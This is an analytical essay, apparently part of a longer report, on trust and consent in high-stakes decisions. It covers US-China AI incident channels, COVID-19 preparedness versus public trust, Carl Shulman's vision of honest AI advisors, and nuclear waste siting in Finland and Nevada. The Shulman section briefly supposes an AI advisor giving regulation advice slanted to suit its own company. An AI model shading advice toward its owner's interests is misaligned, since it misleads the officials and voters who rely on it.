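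Some unofficial participants are still involved. For its commentary on the November agenda, Yuyuan Tantian spoke to core participants in unofficial US-China dialogues, a former OpenAI engineer and Jerry McNerney, a Californian state senator. McNerney thought his state could start building trust and rules while federal cooperation moved slowly. In October, specialists at the Brookings Institution in Washington also discussed practical steps, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). An election does not remove these people from their posts, but like the American scientists who visited Moscow in 1983, they cannot tell whether anyone in power is listening.

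The military talks carried over most clearly. While Trump and Xi were in Shenzhen, officers from both countries met in Shanghai under the 1998 maritime agreement and chose topics for 2027. Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) also reports that a working group on crisis communication, which first met in 2020, held its fourth meeting on 2 and 3 November. A new official can take over a scheduled meeting with a fixed agenda much more easily than a predecessor's friendships. The schedule isn't very secure, though, since Beijing suspended the maritime talks for twenty months.

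The expected loss of personal relationships is easy to estimate roughly. Suppose that each member of a pair of officials has a 25 per cent chance of leaving office in any given year. The chance that both are still in place after *n* years is

$$0.75^{2n}$$

which is 56 per cent after one year, 32 per cent after two and 6 per cent after five. Five years is also the Forethought researchers' central guess for the hundredfold growth in research capacity. A government could build several such relationships at once. With three independent pairs, the chance that at least one survives two years is 68 per cent. But an American election can remove most political appointees on the same day, so three pairs of appointees may be worth little more than one. Career diplomats, officers and scientists would make the pairs more independent, although they may have less access to the leaders.

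### Personal rapport

Trump and Xi are closer than Johnson and Kosygin were in 1967. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that Xi welcomed Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any other foreign leader since taking power in 2012. Trump told Xi that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". Three days earlier, his Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres.

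Frequent meetings probably help. According to etnet, Bessent said in his New York speech that the leaders' contacts that year had built mutual understanding. Meetings also give officials a deadline. An order from a leader can get a reluctant ministry to return a call, which could be valuable in a country where subordinates may not dare to answer the phone without permission.

China's response to the chip controls tests the rapport between Xi and Trump. China's commerce ministry said the controls violated the leaders' understandings and threatened countermeasures. But on 24 November it extended the suspension of its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* describes the extension as an apparent bet that Xi's relationship with Trump could get the two countries through the dispute.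 Zhou Mi, a researcher at the commerce ministry, said Beijing recognised that American agencies had "different practices". Blaming an agency allows Beijing to hold back from retaliating without admitting that Trump has let Xi down.

Xi had other reasons for restraint, including his wish for calm relations before a major Communist Party congress in 2027. His concession was also brief. VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) reports that the extension ends on 27 January 2027, about two weeks after the trade truce is due to expire. The day after China announced the extension, Washington announced plans for a 20 per cent tariff on Chinese goods. The friendship may have softened China's response, but it did not prevent either American measure.

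It is also unclear how much the AI talks depend on the friendship. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told the Straits Times that Trump's confidence in America's lead gives him more room to approve them. Chinese state media and commentators had said nearly the opposite in the summer, according to Asia Times (2026): that Washington wanted talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand. If either explanation is right, a change in the race could end the talks even if the two men were still on good terms.

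Trump's own remark implies a time limit on the rapport, since his term ends in January 2029. Until then, its most lasting use would be to get agreed terms in writing for his successor, such as a definition of an incident. An understanding that only Bessent remembers is likely to be of very little use to the next treasury secretary.

### Testing the new channel

It is too early to know whether the incident channel will last, but its builders could learn a good deal about whether it works by testing more than the equipment. The Shakespeare passages sent hourly to test the Moscow line never showed that the line stopped at the Pentagon. A drill that required a senior official on the other side to read a message and reply might have shown this in 1963. Beijing and Washington could run such drills at unannounced times and record how long each reply took. They could also report small, real incidents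 to each other, including embarrassing ones, which would be better evidence of good faith than test messages.

Such drills would still not show whether the channel would work after another balloon incident or a collision. If Beijing cut off contact to punish Washington for an arms sale to Taiwan, it might cut the AI channel too. The two governments could promise in advance to keep it open during other disputes. The promise would become more credible each time they kept it, perhaps starting with the dispute over chips.

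AI advisors could do much of the remaining technical work, such as drafting definitions of an incident, translating messages, tracing an agent to the servers it was running on and assembling the logs within minutes. Speed matters because AI agents can do a lot of damage in half a day, which is how long Khrushchev's letter took to arrive. An advisor could also send the first alert automatically, even when officials are asleep.

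The recipient would still have to believe the message. If an American AI system has just broken into a Chinese network, Chinese officials have good reason to doubt a reassurance from another American AI system, especially if the same company built both. They might accept logs from equipment that both sides had inspected, but the two governments would have to agree on the equipment before the incident. Chinese officials would also want to hear from a person with the authority to order a shutdown. At the session on 27 November, the two governments could agree on who that person is and exchange telephone numbers.

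## COVID-19: preparedness plans compared with public trust

A crisis line can work if a few officials believe each other. In a pandemic, millions of people have to decide within weeks whether to believe their government when it tells them to stay home, wear a mask or accept a new vaccine. A government can prepare by writing plans and building laboratories, or by earning people's trust. COVID-19 let researchers compare the two approaches.

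On 24 October 2019, about two months before the first reports of COVID-19 from Wuhan, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (a Washington security organisation) and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security launched the Global Health Security (GHS) Index. It rated 195 countries from 0 to 100 in six categories: preventing outbreaks, detecting them, responding quickly, treating the sick, following international norms, and "risk environment", which covers the political, social and economic conditions that make a country vulnerable. The scores were based on public information, so they mostly reflect the plans and resources a country had, and much less how well it would use them.

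The United States ranked first in the 2019 Global Health Security (GHS) Index with 83.5 and Britain second with 77.9, while the average was only about 40 (CIDRAP's *Inaugural Global Health Security Index notes wide readiness gaps*). The launch announcement, GHS Index's *Inaugural Global Health Security Index Finds No Country Is Prepared for Epidemics* (2019), warned that even the leaders were not fully prepared. GHS Index's *United States* gives the country a perfect 100 for response planning and for risk communication, but 0 for exercising the plans. When the American response to COVID-19 went badly, GHS Index's *The U.S. and COVID-19* pointed to a second zero, for public confidence in government, which fewer than a quarter of Americans had.

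### Trust in the 2022 Lancet study

In *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Lancet, 2022), Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues in the COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators compared 177 countries and territories from January 2020 to September 2021. They looked separately at how many people caught the virus and what share of the infected died. Staying at home can prevent an infection but can't help someone already in hospital, so different kinds of preparation might affect the two outcomes.

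The team first adjusted for conditions that a health ministry can't easily change. For infections, these were the season, altitude, population density, national income and likely earlier exposure to related viruses. For deaths among the infected, age mattered most and accounted for about 47 per cent of the differences between countries. The team also adjusted the death figures for factors including income, body weight, smoking, air pollution, cancer and lung disease. They then compared the adjusted outcomes with measures of preparedness, health care, government and trust, one measure at a time.

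The GHS Index was not associated with either outcome, and neither was the Joint External Evaluation, a voluntary assessment run by the World Health Organization (WHO). Burundi, the Philippines and the Dominican Republic had low scores but also low adjusted rates of infection and death. Trust in government and trust between people, which surveys measured by asking whether "most people can be trusted", were both associated with fewer infections, but neither was associated with a lower death rate among the infected. Trust in science had no significant association with either outcome.

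To show how large the associations were, Bollyky and colleagues estimated what would have happened if every country had at least as much trust as Denmark, which is at about the 75th percentile. If trust prevents infections, Danish levels of trust in government might have reduced infections worldwide by 12.9 per cent (uncertainty interval 5.7 to 17.8), and Danish levels of trust between people by 40.3 per cent (24.3 to 51.4). The researchers suggest that people who trust their neighbours are more willing to follow a rule because they expect the neighbours to follow it too. Among richer countries, where vaccines were easier to get, those with more of either kind of trust also vaccinated more people.

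These effects are large, but they hold only if trust itself reduced infections. The trust surveys date from 2017 to 2021, so some people answered them after seeing how their government had handled the virus, and a good response may have produced some of the trust that appears to explain it. Trust between people also tends to be low where inequality and corruption are high. Kavanagh, Stiglitz and colleagues argue in *The Inequality–Pandemic Cycle* that inequality predicts worse outcomes, both within and between countries. Bollyky and colleagues found no significant association with income inequality, but testing such closely related causes one at a time can't reliably separate them. Even after the researchers accounted for trust, about 61 per cent of the differences in infections remained unexplained.

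### Why later studies disagreed

The first studies of the GHS Index had produced an even stranger result, in which better-prepared countries seemed to have more deaths. This was partly because they kept more complete records of deaths, as Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues (2024) found in *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness*. Rich countries also tend to have both high scores and many old people, whom the virus was far more likely to kill. These effects can reverse a comparison between two countries.

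| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| GHS Index score | 80 | 30 |
| Reported deaths per 100,000 people | 180 | 15 |
| Actual deaths per 100,000 | 200 | 150 |
| Deaths expected from the population's age | 200 | 50 |
| Actual deaths divided by expected deaths | 1 | 3 |

Country A records nine in ten of its COVID-19 deaths, while Country B records only one in ten. Based on recorded deaths, A appears to have done twelve times worse than B. When all deaths are counted, A has still done a third worse. After also adjusting for age, B has done three times worse than A.

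Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, made this kind of correction for 183 countries. They started from excess deaths, the number above what would be normal without a pandemic, which doesn't depend on doctors identifying the virus. They divided it by the deaths each country would have had if every age group had died at the American rate:

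$$\text{mortality ratio} = \frac{\text{excess deaths}}{\sum_i u_i\,p_i}$$

Here *u* is the American COVID-19 death rate in age group *i*, and *p* is the number of people of that age in the country. Higher scores were associated with slightly more deaths before the age correction (a correlation of 0.11) and with fewer deaths after it (−0.39). Among countries with similar incomes, a score five points higher was associated with a mortality ratio 0.21 lower, compared with a world average ratio of 1.79.

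Grouping islands with other jurisdictions had also hidden part of the relationship between preparedness scores and deaths. *The Global Health Security Index*, by Boyd, Baker and Wilson, describes their 2025 study, which separated 47 islands from 142 other jurisdictions. Islands averaged 59 excess deaths per 100,000 people, compared with 193 elsewhere. Scores made no meaningful difference to deaths on the islands, probably because many of them could close their borders. Among the other jurisdictions, a country with 100 excess deaths per 100,000 could expect about 27 fewer if its score were ten points higher. The study used scores from 2019, so nobody could have adjusted them in response to the pandemic.

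The correlation between preparedness scores and deaths also changed over time. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, found that among major EU countries and Britain, those with higher scores tended to have more deaths early in the pandemic. The correlation had vanished by the end of 2020, and by July 2021 countries with higher scores tended to have fewer deaths.

The Lancet team corrected for under-reporting and age, so overlooking them does not explain the disagreement. Some of it probably comes from the choice of outcome. A well-prepared country might have slightly fewer infections and slightly fewer deaths per infection. Neither difference might be clear enough to detect alone, but total deaths combine the two.

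The treatment of income may matter more. Bollyky and colleagues removed the influence of income from the infection and death figures, but then compared the results with preparedness scores that still partly reflected income. In a simple linear model, if a score's true effect is *β* and its correlation with income is *r*, this procedure gives

$$\beta\,(1-r^2)$$

With a correlation of 0.7, the measured effect is only about half the true one, which makes it easier to miss. The procedure would also shrink the effect of trust wherever trust correlates with income, so the trust result is harder to dismiss than the null result for preparedness. In a 2024 reply, which Boyd and colleagues cite, members of the Lancet team argue that tests of preparedness measures must properly account for national income.

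The case for the Index also has weaknesses. Ledesma and colleagues tested 57 measures, enough that a few could look important by chance, so they set a stricter significance threshold (*p* below 0.0009). When they accounted for income, the overall score narrowly missed it, at 0.0015. Their result also depends on which estimates of excess deaths are used. They used the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation's, as the Lancet team had, but the association with the overall score disappeared when they switched to estimates from the WHO or The Economist. In countries scoring below 40, the Institute's estimates are generally two to three times the WHO's, and few of those countries have death records good enough to show which is right. Several of the researchers also worked for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which helped create the Index.

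The risk environment category had the strongest association with lower mortality in both of the later studies, and in the work by Ledesma and colleagues it was the only category still associated with lower mortality after the switch of data. Bollyky and colleagues, however, found no association even for this category. It includes public confidence in government, but also inequality, infrastructure and government effectiveness. Effectiveness had a correlation of −0.60 with the mortality ratio, confidence −0.37 and trust in medical advice only −0.22. Perhaps government competence both reduced deaths and led citizens to trust their governments.

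Comparisons between countries are unlikely to settle whether preparedness plans or public trust mattered more. Good data exist for only one such pandemic, and each country's plans, habits and leaders all affected it at once, so their effects are hard to separate. Plans and trust may also depend on each other, since a plan to trace infected people's contacts fails if nobody will name them. The comparisons do make it hard to believe that a high preparedness score was enough to keep mortality low. Of the 57 high-income countries that Ledesma and colleagues studied, 40 had a lower mortality ratio than the United States, which had a high score.

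### Can a government raise trust on purpose?

A health ministry could know all this and still be unable to use it. Bollyky and colleagues treated altitude as a condition that governments cannot change, and trust might be another. It is not clear, for example, that anyone could raise trust in Bolivia to Denmark's level.

Bollyky and colleagues are more hopeful, and say governments can build trust between crises and even during one by giving people accurate information early and admitting what is still uncertain. Their main examples come from the Ebola epidemic in West Africa. In Liberia, communities celebrated survivors, and youth leaders, pastors and imams trained to visit households daily to look for new cases. In Sierra Leone, local liaison teams working with the WHO made people more willing to accept vaccine trials.

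These cases suggest that organisers can win cooperation within months in places where people have good reason to distrust the state. They are weaker evidence that a government can raise trust in itself. The imam visiting a Liberian household already had a relationship with the family, and the government relied on it. International help with treatment and burials also arrived during the epidemic, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from trust. Surveys in Liberia and the Democratic Republic of the Congo found that people who trusted the government were more likely to follow its advice, but this does not show that a programme had created the trust.

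Researchers could get more convincing evidence by surveying the same people before and after a campaign to raise trust, and comparing them with people in similar towns without one. They could repeat the survey a year or two later to see whether any effect lasted. They would also have to check what people did, because it is much easier to tell an interviewer that you trust the government than to stay at home without pay.

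Even a successful campaign might achieve only part of what the Lancet figures suggest. Suppose that governments closed a tenth of the gap to Danish levels, measured on the logarithmic scale that the Lancet team used. Treating the world as a single country, infections would fall by roughly

$$1-(1-0.403)^{0.1} \approx 5\%$$

for trust between people, and by about 1.4 per cent for trust in government. Five per cent of a pandemic is still a very large number of people, but a health minister might reasonably spend the money on vaccines instead.

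Trust can also be lost. The National Academy of Medicine's *Closing the Deal* (December 2025) noted that trust in science and public health was falling among many populations. A government that relied on its 2019 level of trust may therefore have less in the next pandemic. Surveys measure trust every year, so the government can at least find out. The Index recorded the lack of confidence in American government before the first case, which is much better feedback than the scientists visiting Moscow had in 1983. It also gave the United States no credit for exercising its plans.

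Building relationships with people the public already trusts looks easier to do in advance than raising trust across a whole country. A health ministry can find out which pastors, nurses or football coaches people listen to, and work with them on ordinary problems such as measles vaccination. It would learn within a season whether they return its calls and whether parents bring their children. These relationships could lapse when officials or budgets change, but the ministry would notice at the next round of vaccinations. Asking a town to accept a particular project, such as a nuclear waste store, is a different task because residents can inspect the plans and bargain over the terms.

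### A pandemic with AI advisors

Carl Shulman, a researcher who writes about the effects of advanced AI, believes good advice could have prevented most of the damage from COVID-19. In a 2024 interview with Rob Wiblin on the 80,000 Hours podcast, he described how each stage of the pandemic might have gone if leaders, officials and voters had had AI advisors that were highly capable and demonstrably honest.

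Shulman put the economic damage from COVID-19 at over 10 trillion dollars and thought that spending 100 billion a year on prevention would have been worthwhile. If a disaster of that size has a 2 per cent chance each year (an invented figure), the expected loss is 200 billion dollars a year, so spending 100 billion breaks even if it halves the risk. Many people who studied pandemics already understood the danger, as Shulman said, but governments did not act on the advice they had.

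In his version of early 2020, AI systems recognise the new disease from hospital reports in Wuhan. They warn China's leaders that a cover-up could hurt them, and give local officials a safe excuse for reporting bad news. In Washington, an AI advisor tells the president that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) has botched its own test while preventing others from testing. It also finds the delays in vaccine development, including a committee breaking for the weekend when it could have decided three days sooner. It recommends spending at least ten times as much on vaccines and running challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect vaccinated volunteers to get results faster. Later, voters who distrust vaccines hear from an AI they trust that refusing vaccination is a mistake.

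The benefits depend on advice and trust in different proportions.

| Stage | What better advice adds | Who has to trust it |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention before the outbreak | Little, since experts already knew the danger | Governments, for years without a visible result |
| First cases in Wuhan | Earlier detection and a forecast of the damage | Local officials and their superiors |
| Testing in the United States | Quick diagnosis of the CDC's mistake | The president and his staff |
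| Vaccine development | Faster trials and larger orders | Leaders and regulators, and voters if politicians are to escape blame |
| Vaccination | Answers to people's individual doubts | Most of the public |

Shulman's case is strongest in the middle of the table, where only a few powerful people have to believe the advisor. He points out that leaders could use systems their own allies had built or checked, and that they would have strong reason to listen because the pandemic threatened their careers. A president who trusts his AI can overrule the CDC without convincing the public, and capable AI could also give him a nearly unlimited staff to follow up on the order. If this is right, much of what looks like a failure of trust in 2020 was bad information and slow administration.

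The argument is weaker where it relies on the public. Shulman expects politicians to take more risks if they can cite the advice of HonestGPT, his imaginary AI advisor, because voters would blame anyone who ignored it. This works only if "everyone knows that HonestGPT is saying this", as he put it, and believes that the AI is honest. Wiblin objected that people often distrust sources with excellent records. He also asked whether the opposition might want advice on how to delay a vaccine until after the election. Shulman replied that most people would find such a plan horrible and that AI could help voters see who was responsible. But voters would then have to accept an AI's judgement about their own party.

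Shulman also argued that an advisor need not convince everybody, since 5 per cent of voters who took it seriously could decide elections. That may be true of elections, but viruses are less sensitive to swing voters. If each infected person would otherwise infect three others, an outbreak shrinks only when more than

$$1-\frac{1}{3} \approx 67\%$$

of people are immune. If half the population will take a vaccine that fully blocks transmission, persuading another 5 per cent protects those people but still leaves the country well short.

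Shulman's suggestion for sceptical conservatives is more promising. He imagines them hearing the case for vaccines from Grok, the AI built by Elon Musk's company, or from another AI built by their own side. This resembles Liberia's use of imams and might work for the same reason. It also requires AI companies with opposing politics to build systems that agree on the facts. Shulman's best guess is that they mostly will, but he notes that people tend to choose news that flatters their side, and that some may want an AI that does the same.

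An AI could earn a reputation much faster than a health minister can, because it might answer thousands of questions a day that people can check for themselves, about train times, tax forms or the weather. But correct answers to such questions are poor evidence of what the system would do when its owner had something to lose. Shulman gives the example of someone who asks ChatGPT how to regulate OpenAI and gets a proposal that suits OpenAI. He accepts that society may need to do a lot of work to test and verify claims that AI advice is honest before it can rely on that advice when the stakes are high.

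That work would have to start well before the next outbreak, because a new virus may leave only weeks to convince a whole country to trust AI advice. A public health agency, or several with different political backing, could start publishing each AI system's forecasts of ordinary flu seasons alongside what later happened. The forecasts could also cover questions on which the system's owner stands to lose money, such as whether a drug it has invested in works.

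## Nuclear waste siting in Finland and the United States

Spent nuclear fuel stays dangerous for tens of thousands of years, and the usual plan is to bury it deep in stable rock, which means somebody has to live near it. Finland and the United States both began looking for a site in the early 1980s. In October 2026 the Finnish government licensed Onkalo, the world's first permanent repository for spent fuel. The American government has spent nearly 15 billion dollars on Yucca Mountain in Nevada, which has test tunnels but no waste.

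Broadly, the outcomes differed because Finland asked a town for its consent, while the United States overruled a state. But the Finnish town already had reactors and badly wanted the tax income, so its consent may have depended on conditions that other governments could not easily reproduce.

### Why people accept a decision

People may accept a decision because they expect good results, because they had a say, or because the procedure was fair. Political scientists call these output, input and throughput legitimacy. A woman living near a proposed repository might accept it because she thinks it will be safe and will pay for a new school, or because her council was free to refuse it. She might also oppose the repository but still accept the decision, because the inspectors were independent and every candidate town faced the same rules.

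Each kind of legitimacy can exist without the others. A council can vote freely on a deal that its leaders made in private, and a fair inquiry can recommend a terrible plan. A nuclear waste site is hard to judge by its results, because nobody alive today will see most of them. Residents have to judge promises of safety by the past behaviour of the people making them.

### How Eurajoki came to agree

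In 1983 the Finnish government told its nuclear power companies to choose a site by the end of 2000, have construction plans ready by the end of 2010 and prepare to start burying fuel in about 2020, though it still preferred to send the waste abroad. In *The decision in principle by the Government on 21 December 2000* (2001), ministers saw no reason to change this schedule.

The power company Teollisuuden Voima (TVO) has run reactors since the late 1970s at Olkiluoto, in the west-coast municipality of Eurajoki. It screened the whole country for suitable rock and in 1987 picked five areas for preliminary drilling. It met opposition in all five. Under the Nuclear Energy Act of 1987, any repository needed the approval of the local council, and the government could not overrule a refusal.

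Eurajoki's official municipal report contained a sentence forbidding a repository. The council voted in 1993 to keep that sentence and in December 1994 to delete it. Between the two votes, Parliament banned exports and imports of nuclear waste, so Finnish fuel had to stay in Finland and foreign fuel could not be brought in. *Compensation as Means for Local Acceptance* (Kojo, 2008) also gives a financial reason for the change. Councillors had come to believe that TVO might build the repository a few hundred metres away in the neighbouring municipality, which would then collect the tax.

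In 1995 the Finnish nuclear companies set up a joint firm, Posiva, to dispose of their spent fuel. By the late 1990s it had four candidate sites: the reactor towns of Eurajoki and Loviisa, and two places without reactors, Kuhmo and Äänekoski. A safety assessment concluded that any of them could meet the requirements, so social acceptance and infrastructure counted for more in the choice, as Nuclear Engineering International reports.

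Eurajoki and the companies bargained in a working party that met 21 times between January 1998 and January 2000. Kojo reconstructed the talks from the minutes, which researchers could read only after a court ruling in 2006. The municipality wanted a new home for the elderly, and Posiva agreed to lend it €6.9 million to build one. Posiva also agreed to rent the existing home, a mansion called Vuojoki, for enough to pay off the loan. In May 1999 the council approved this by 20 votes to 7, on condition that Posiva consider no other site.

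TVO had meanwhile won an appeal against its 1993 property tax. In December 1999 it appealed against the 1994 tax too, which would cost the municipality another €1.19 million if it succeeded. Eurajoki's negotiators insisted on agreeing compensation before the council voted on the repository. Among other things, TVO offered to buy an area of water from the municipality for €840,000 and to pay €50,000 a year for five years into a local business fund. On 24 January 2000 the council approved the repository, again by 20 votes to 7.

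The regulator, STUK, had also found no safety obstacle at that stage, so the national government was able to approve the project in principle that December. Parliament ratified the decision on 18 May 2001 by 159 votes to 3, with 37 members absent and one abstaining, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Finland approves world's first waste site*.

Residents had less say in this than their council. Posiva sent a description of the project to every household in the area, and the ministry held a public hearing in Eurajoki, but the bargaining took place in the working party. In one draft, the municipality justified a higher property tax on the repository by citing the extra safety risk, but it removed this argument after the companies commented on it. Unlike Swedish municipalities, Eurajoki had no public money for its own information work on the project.

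### How Nevada came to refuse

The US Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982 required the Department of Energy to compare several sites. The host state could veto the final choice, but Congress could override the veto by a simple majority in each house. By 1987 the department had narrowed its list to sites in Texas, Washington state and Nevada. Congress then amended the Act and told the department to study only Yucca Mountain, about 100 miles north-west of Las Vegas.

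Studying one site was cheaper than studying three. But Texas and Washington also had much more influential members of Congress than Nevada did, and Nevadans understandably concluded that Congress had chosen their state because it was politically weak. Nevada also had no nuclear power stations, so it would be taking the waste from other people's electricity.

Governor Kenny Guinn vetoed the site in April 2002, but Congress had overridden him by July. The department applied for a construction licence in 2008. By then, Harry Reid of Nevada led the Senate, and Barack Obama was promising to end the project. The Obama administration moved to withdraw the application in 2010, and Congress stopped funding the work the following year. OKdiario's *America built a nuclear tomb under the Nevada desert* cites a finding by Congress's auditors that the department gave no technical or safety reason for ending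 the programme.

Congress needed to override Nevada only once, but building a repository takes decades of annual budgets. Suppose that opponents have a 3 per cent chance each year of gaining enough power to stop the work. The chance that it survives for 30 years is then

$$0.97^{30} \approx 40\%$$

Nevada could lose in 2002 and wait. Winning the state's agreement would have lowered the yearly risk, which the override did nothing to reduce.

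Yucca Mountain is still the only repository site the law permits for this waste, but its licensing hearing has stopped. In July 2026 the Department of Energy reached preliminary agreements with Utah, Tennessee, Oklahoma, Louisiana and Idaho on possible "Nuclear Lifecycle Innovation Campuses", which could make nuclear fuel as well as dispose of it. The department had reviewed 28 applications from 26 states (Pahrump Valley Times, *‘Yucca Mountain is dead’*). It expects that Congress will have to change the law first, and Nevada's two senators have reintroduced a bill to do so (Pahrump Valley Times, *Nevada senators want to ensure Yucca Mountain nuclear repository ‘remains dead’*). More than 95,000 tonnes of waste have built up around the country (Patteson, 2026, *Five states selected as candidates for nuclear waste storage*).

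Asking for volunteers is a clear improvement on 1987, but a governor can volunteer a site without the town's agreement. West Virginia offered several places, including an old quarry near Harpers Ferry. Residents and local officials found out only after the state had submitted the proposal, and the governor withdrew it when they objected (Homeland Security News Wire's *America's Nuclear Waste Impasse*). The five remaining states will also have to find their own money. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists told Straight Arrow that the federal government was only giving them a stamp of approval (*The US has a nuclear waste problem*).

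| Basis for acceptance | Finland | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Good results | Reactors with a long local record, tax income, a regulator that people trusted | Very extensive studies, but little benefit for a state without reactors |
| Having a say | A council veto that nobody could override | A state veto that Congress did override |
| Fair procedure | A fixed timetable and four candidates, but private bargaining over money | Congress ended the comparison of sites in 1987 |

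### Would Eurajoki have agreed anyway?

Familiarity with reactors is the strongest alternative to the veto as an explanation for local acceptance. Acceptance was highest in Eurajoki and Loviisa, which had reactors, and markedly lower in Kuhmo and Äänekoski, which did not. All four places had the same veto and regulator and were in the same small country, so none of these factors can explain the difference.

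But living beside reactors was not enough to make residents support waste disposal. *Pride-effect in a nuclear community* (Kojo and Kari, 2010) cites annual surveys in which over half of Eurajoki's residents opposed disposal at Olkiluoto in 1992. By 1999 about 30 per cent did, and support had risen from around 40 per cent to over 60. The reactors were running the whole time, so something else must have changed people's minds. The import ban, the municipality's money troubles and the companies' efforts to win it over all fall within those seven years, and their effects cannot be separated using the surveys.

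Nevadans had also lived near a nuclear site for decades. Yucca Mountain is on the edge of the test site where the federal government exploded more than 900 nuclear devices, and in the 1950s the government assured people downwind that the fallout was harmless. Polls from the late 1980s onwards regularly found that most Nevadans opposed the repository. Familiarity with a nuclear site seems to make people more willing to accept a repository only when those running the site have behaved well.

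Money mattered to Eurajoki's politicians. In the late 1980s TVO supplied about a third of the municipality's tax revenue, and Kojo thinks that earlier accounts of the Finnish success paid too little attention to this dependence. Money seems to have mattered less to residents. In a 2008 survey by Kojo and Kari, support for the repository correlated more strongly with its perceived effect on people's image of Eurajoki (0.46) than with its perceived effect on the economy (0.30) or on jobs (0.27). They interpret this as a sign of local pride.

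That interpretation is a little too strong. Someone who hates the repository will naturally say that it spoils the image of the place, so the two questions partly measure the same feeling. If nearly everyone agrees that a project brings jobs, the answers about jobs can do little to distinguish supporters from opponents.

In the same survey, 42 per cent of respondents accepted enlarging the repository for TVO and Fortum, the companies that own Posiva, but only 19 per cent accepted enlarging it for other Finnish companies. The rock, the regulator and the national government were the same in both cases. Only 245 people from Eurajoki answered, and about four in five recipients did not return the questionnaire, but a gap that wide is unlikely to be an accident. People had consented to particular companies, and their consent did not automatically extend to a newcomer.

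Trust in STUK probably helped too, though as with trust in government during the pandemic, it is hard to tell how much people were responding to the institution's competence. The regulator has since shown that it is willing to delay the project. The ministry wanted STUK's opinion on the operating licence by the end of 2023, but by December 2025 it had extended the deadline three times, partly because Posiva had switched to a different clay for sealing the fuel in and still had to show that it would work (STUK's *Käytetyn ydinpolttoaineen loppusijoitus voi alkaa, kun se tiedetään turvalliseksi*). The delay is good evidence of STUK's independence, but it came more than twenty years too late to influence the council.

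Finland's size looks less important. Sweden has nearly twice as many people, and its nuclear waste company chose a site in 2009, also beside existing reactors and subject to a municipal veto. The United States has run an underground repository in New Mexico for waste from weapons production since 1999. In Eurajoki, 27 councillors made the decision, and the United States also has many small towns.

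Which community gets the veto may matter more. Officials in Nye County, which contains Yucca Mountain, have often supported finishing the licence review, while Nevada's state government has fought it. In Finland the host municipality held the veto, and neighbouring municipalities could only comment. If Nye County had held the American veto, the repository might be open, although people in Las Vegas could reasonably have objected that nobody had consulted them.

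The reactors and the tax income probably made Eurajoki's agreement possible, and the municipal veto gave the companies a reason to seek it. They had begun by searching for suitable rock, but during the 1990s they focused increasingly on finding a municipality that would agree. The US Department of Energy had no comparable reason to look for a willing host, because Congress could overrule Nevada.

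### What the votes told the planners

Finnish planners received unusually frank feedback. The council's 1993 vote showed that they did not have consent, and its 1994 vote showed that they might get it. The council later voted 20–7 on the Vuojoki deal, and eight months after that it split 20–7 again on the repository itself. Annual surveys showed residents moving in the same direction as the council. This feedback let the companies correct their political mistakes while there was still time, though it did not show whether copper canisters will hold for 100,000 years.

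The American planners also had feedback, because Nevada opposed the project loudly for decades and vetoed it at the first legal opportunity. This was excellent information, but the law allowed Congress to disregard it. The no-feedback objection therefore does not apply to this kind of consent, though feedback is of limited use if the people who receive it do not have to change anything.

Eurajoki's consent also lasted, since the law required the council's approval before the decision in principle but not again for the construction licence of 2015 or the operating licence. Public support may have been less durable. In the 2008 survey, 42 per cent agreed with disposing of the companies' waste at Olkiluoto and 36 per cent disagreed, a much narrower margin than in the council. The response rate was about 20 per cent, so the figures may not be comparable with those from the 1990s. But the project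 might have had a harder time if it had needed to win a new local vote every few years.

The operating licence, which the government granted on 22 October 2026, runs until the end of 2070 (OKdiario's *Nadie lo había hecho antes*). Posiva still has to finish its tests, and STUK has to approve them, before any fuel goes underground. The company has not announced a date.

The process took 43 years from the timetable to the licence. Getting consent took at most the first 18, up to Parliament's vote in 2001, and geologists were drilling for much of that time. The local part, from the Eurajoki council's refusal in 1993 to its approval in 2000, took six or seven years. The 25 years after the vote went almost entirely to rock studies, engineering and safety reviews. Posiva dug its research tunnels between 2004 and 2012, partly to test whether the site was suitable (Lehto and Vuorio, 2013, *Current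 Status of the Nuclear Waste Management Programme in Finland*).

These figures replace the invented half-and-half split in the earlier treaty example with real data, and they weaken the case for social preparation. If AI had made those last 25 years ten times faster, the whole process would have taken about 20 years instead of 43. Making the Eurajoki negotiations ten times faster would have saved six years at most. Neither speedup is realistic, since people would still have to dig the tunnels and wait for the groundwater to settle. But the six or seven years of negotiations don't include the relationship that made them possible. Officials from TVO and the municipality had been meeting regularly since the late 1970s to discuss subjects from taxes to tourism. Without consent, the process may also have no end date, as the United States has found.

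### What better analysis could have changed

Yucca Mountain failed even though scientists and engineers had examined about 450 boreholes and eight miles of test tunnels. Nevada objected because of the site's hydrology, volcanoes and earthquake risk, and because waste would be transported through the state's towns. Better models might have settled some of these objections, but only if Nevada had believed them, and the models came from the department it was fighting.

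Analysis was more useful in Finland, where it showed that several sites were good enough. If each safe site has a chance *c* of winning local consent, and the decisions are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* sites agrees is

$$1-(1-c)^n$$

If *c* is 30 per cent, a country with one site has a 30 per cent chance of success and a country with four has a 76 per cent chance. Real towns read the same newspapers, so their decisions are not independent and the true gain is smaller. Still, Finland had other candidate sites if Kuhmo refused, whereas the United States was considering only the Nevada site after 1987.

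A good AI advisor could have warned Congress in 1987 about the risk of a programme with no second choice, and might have estimated the cost of that risk with very little geology. Congress might not have listened, because the members from Texas and Washington had got what they wanted.

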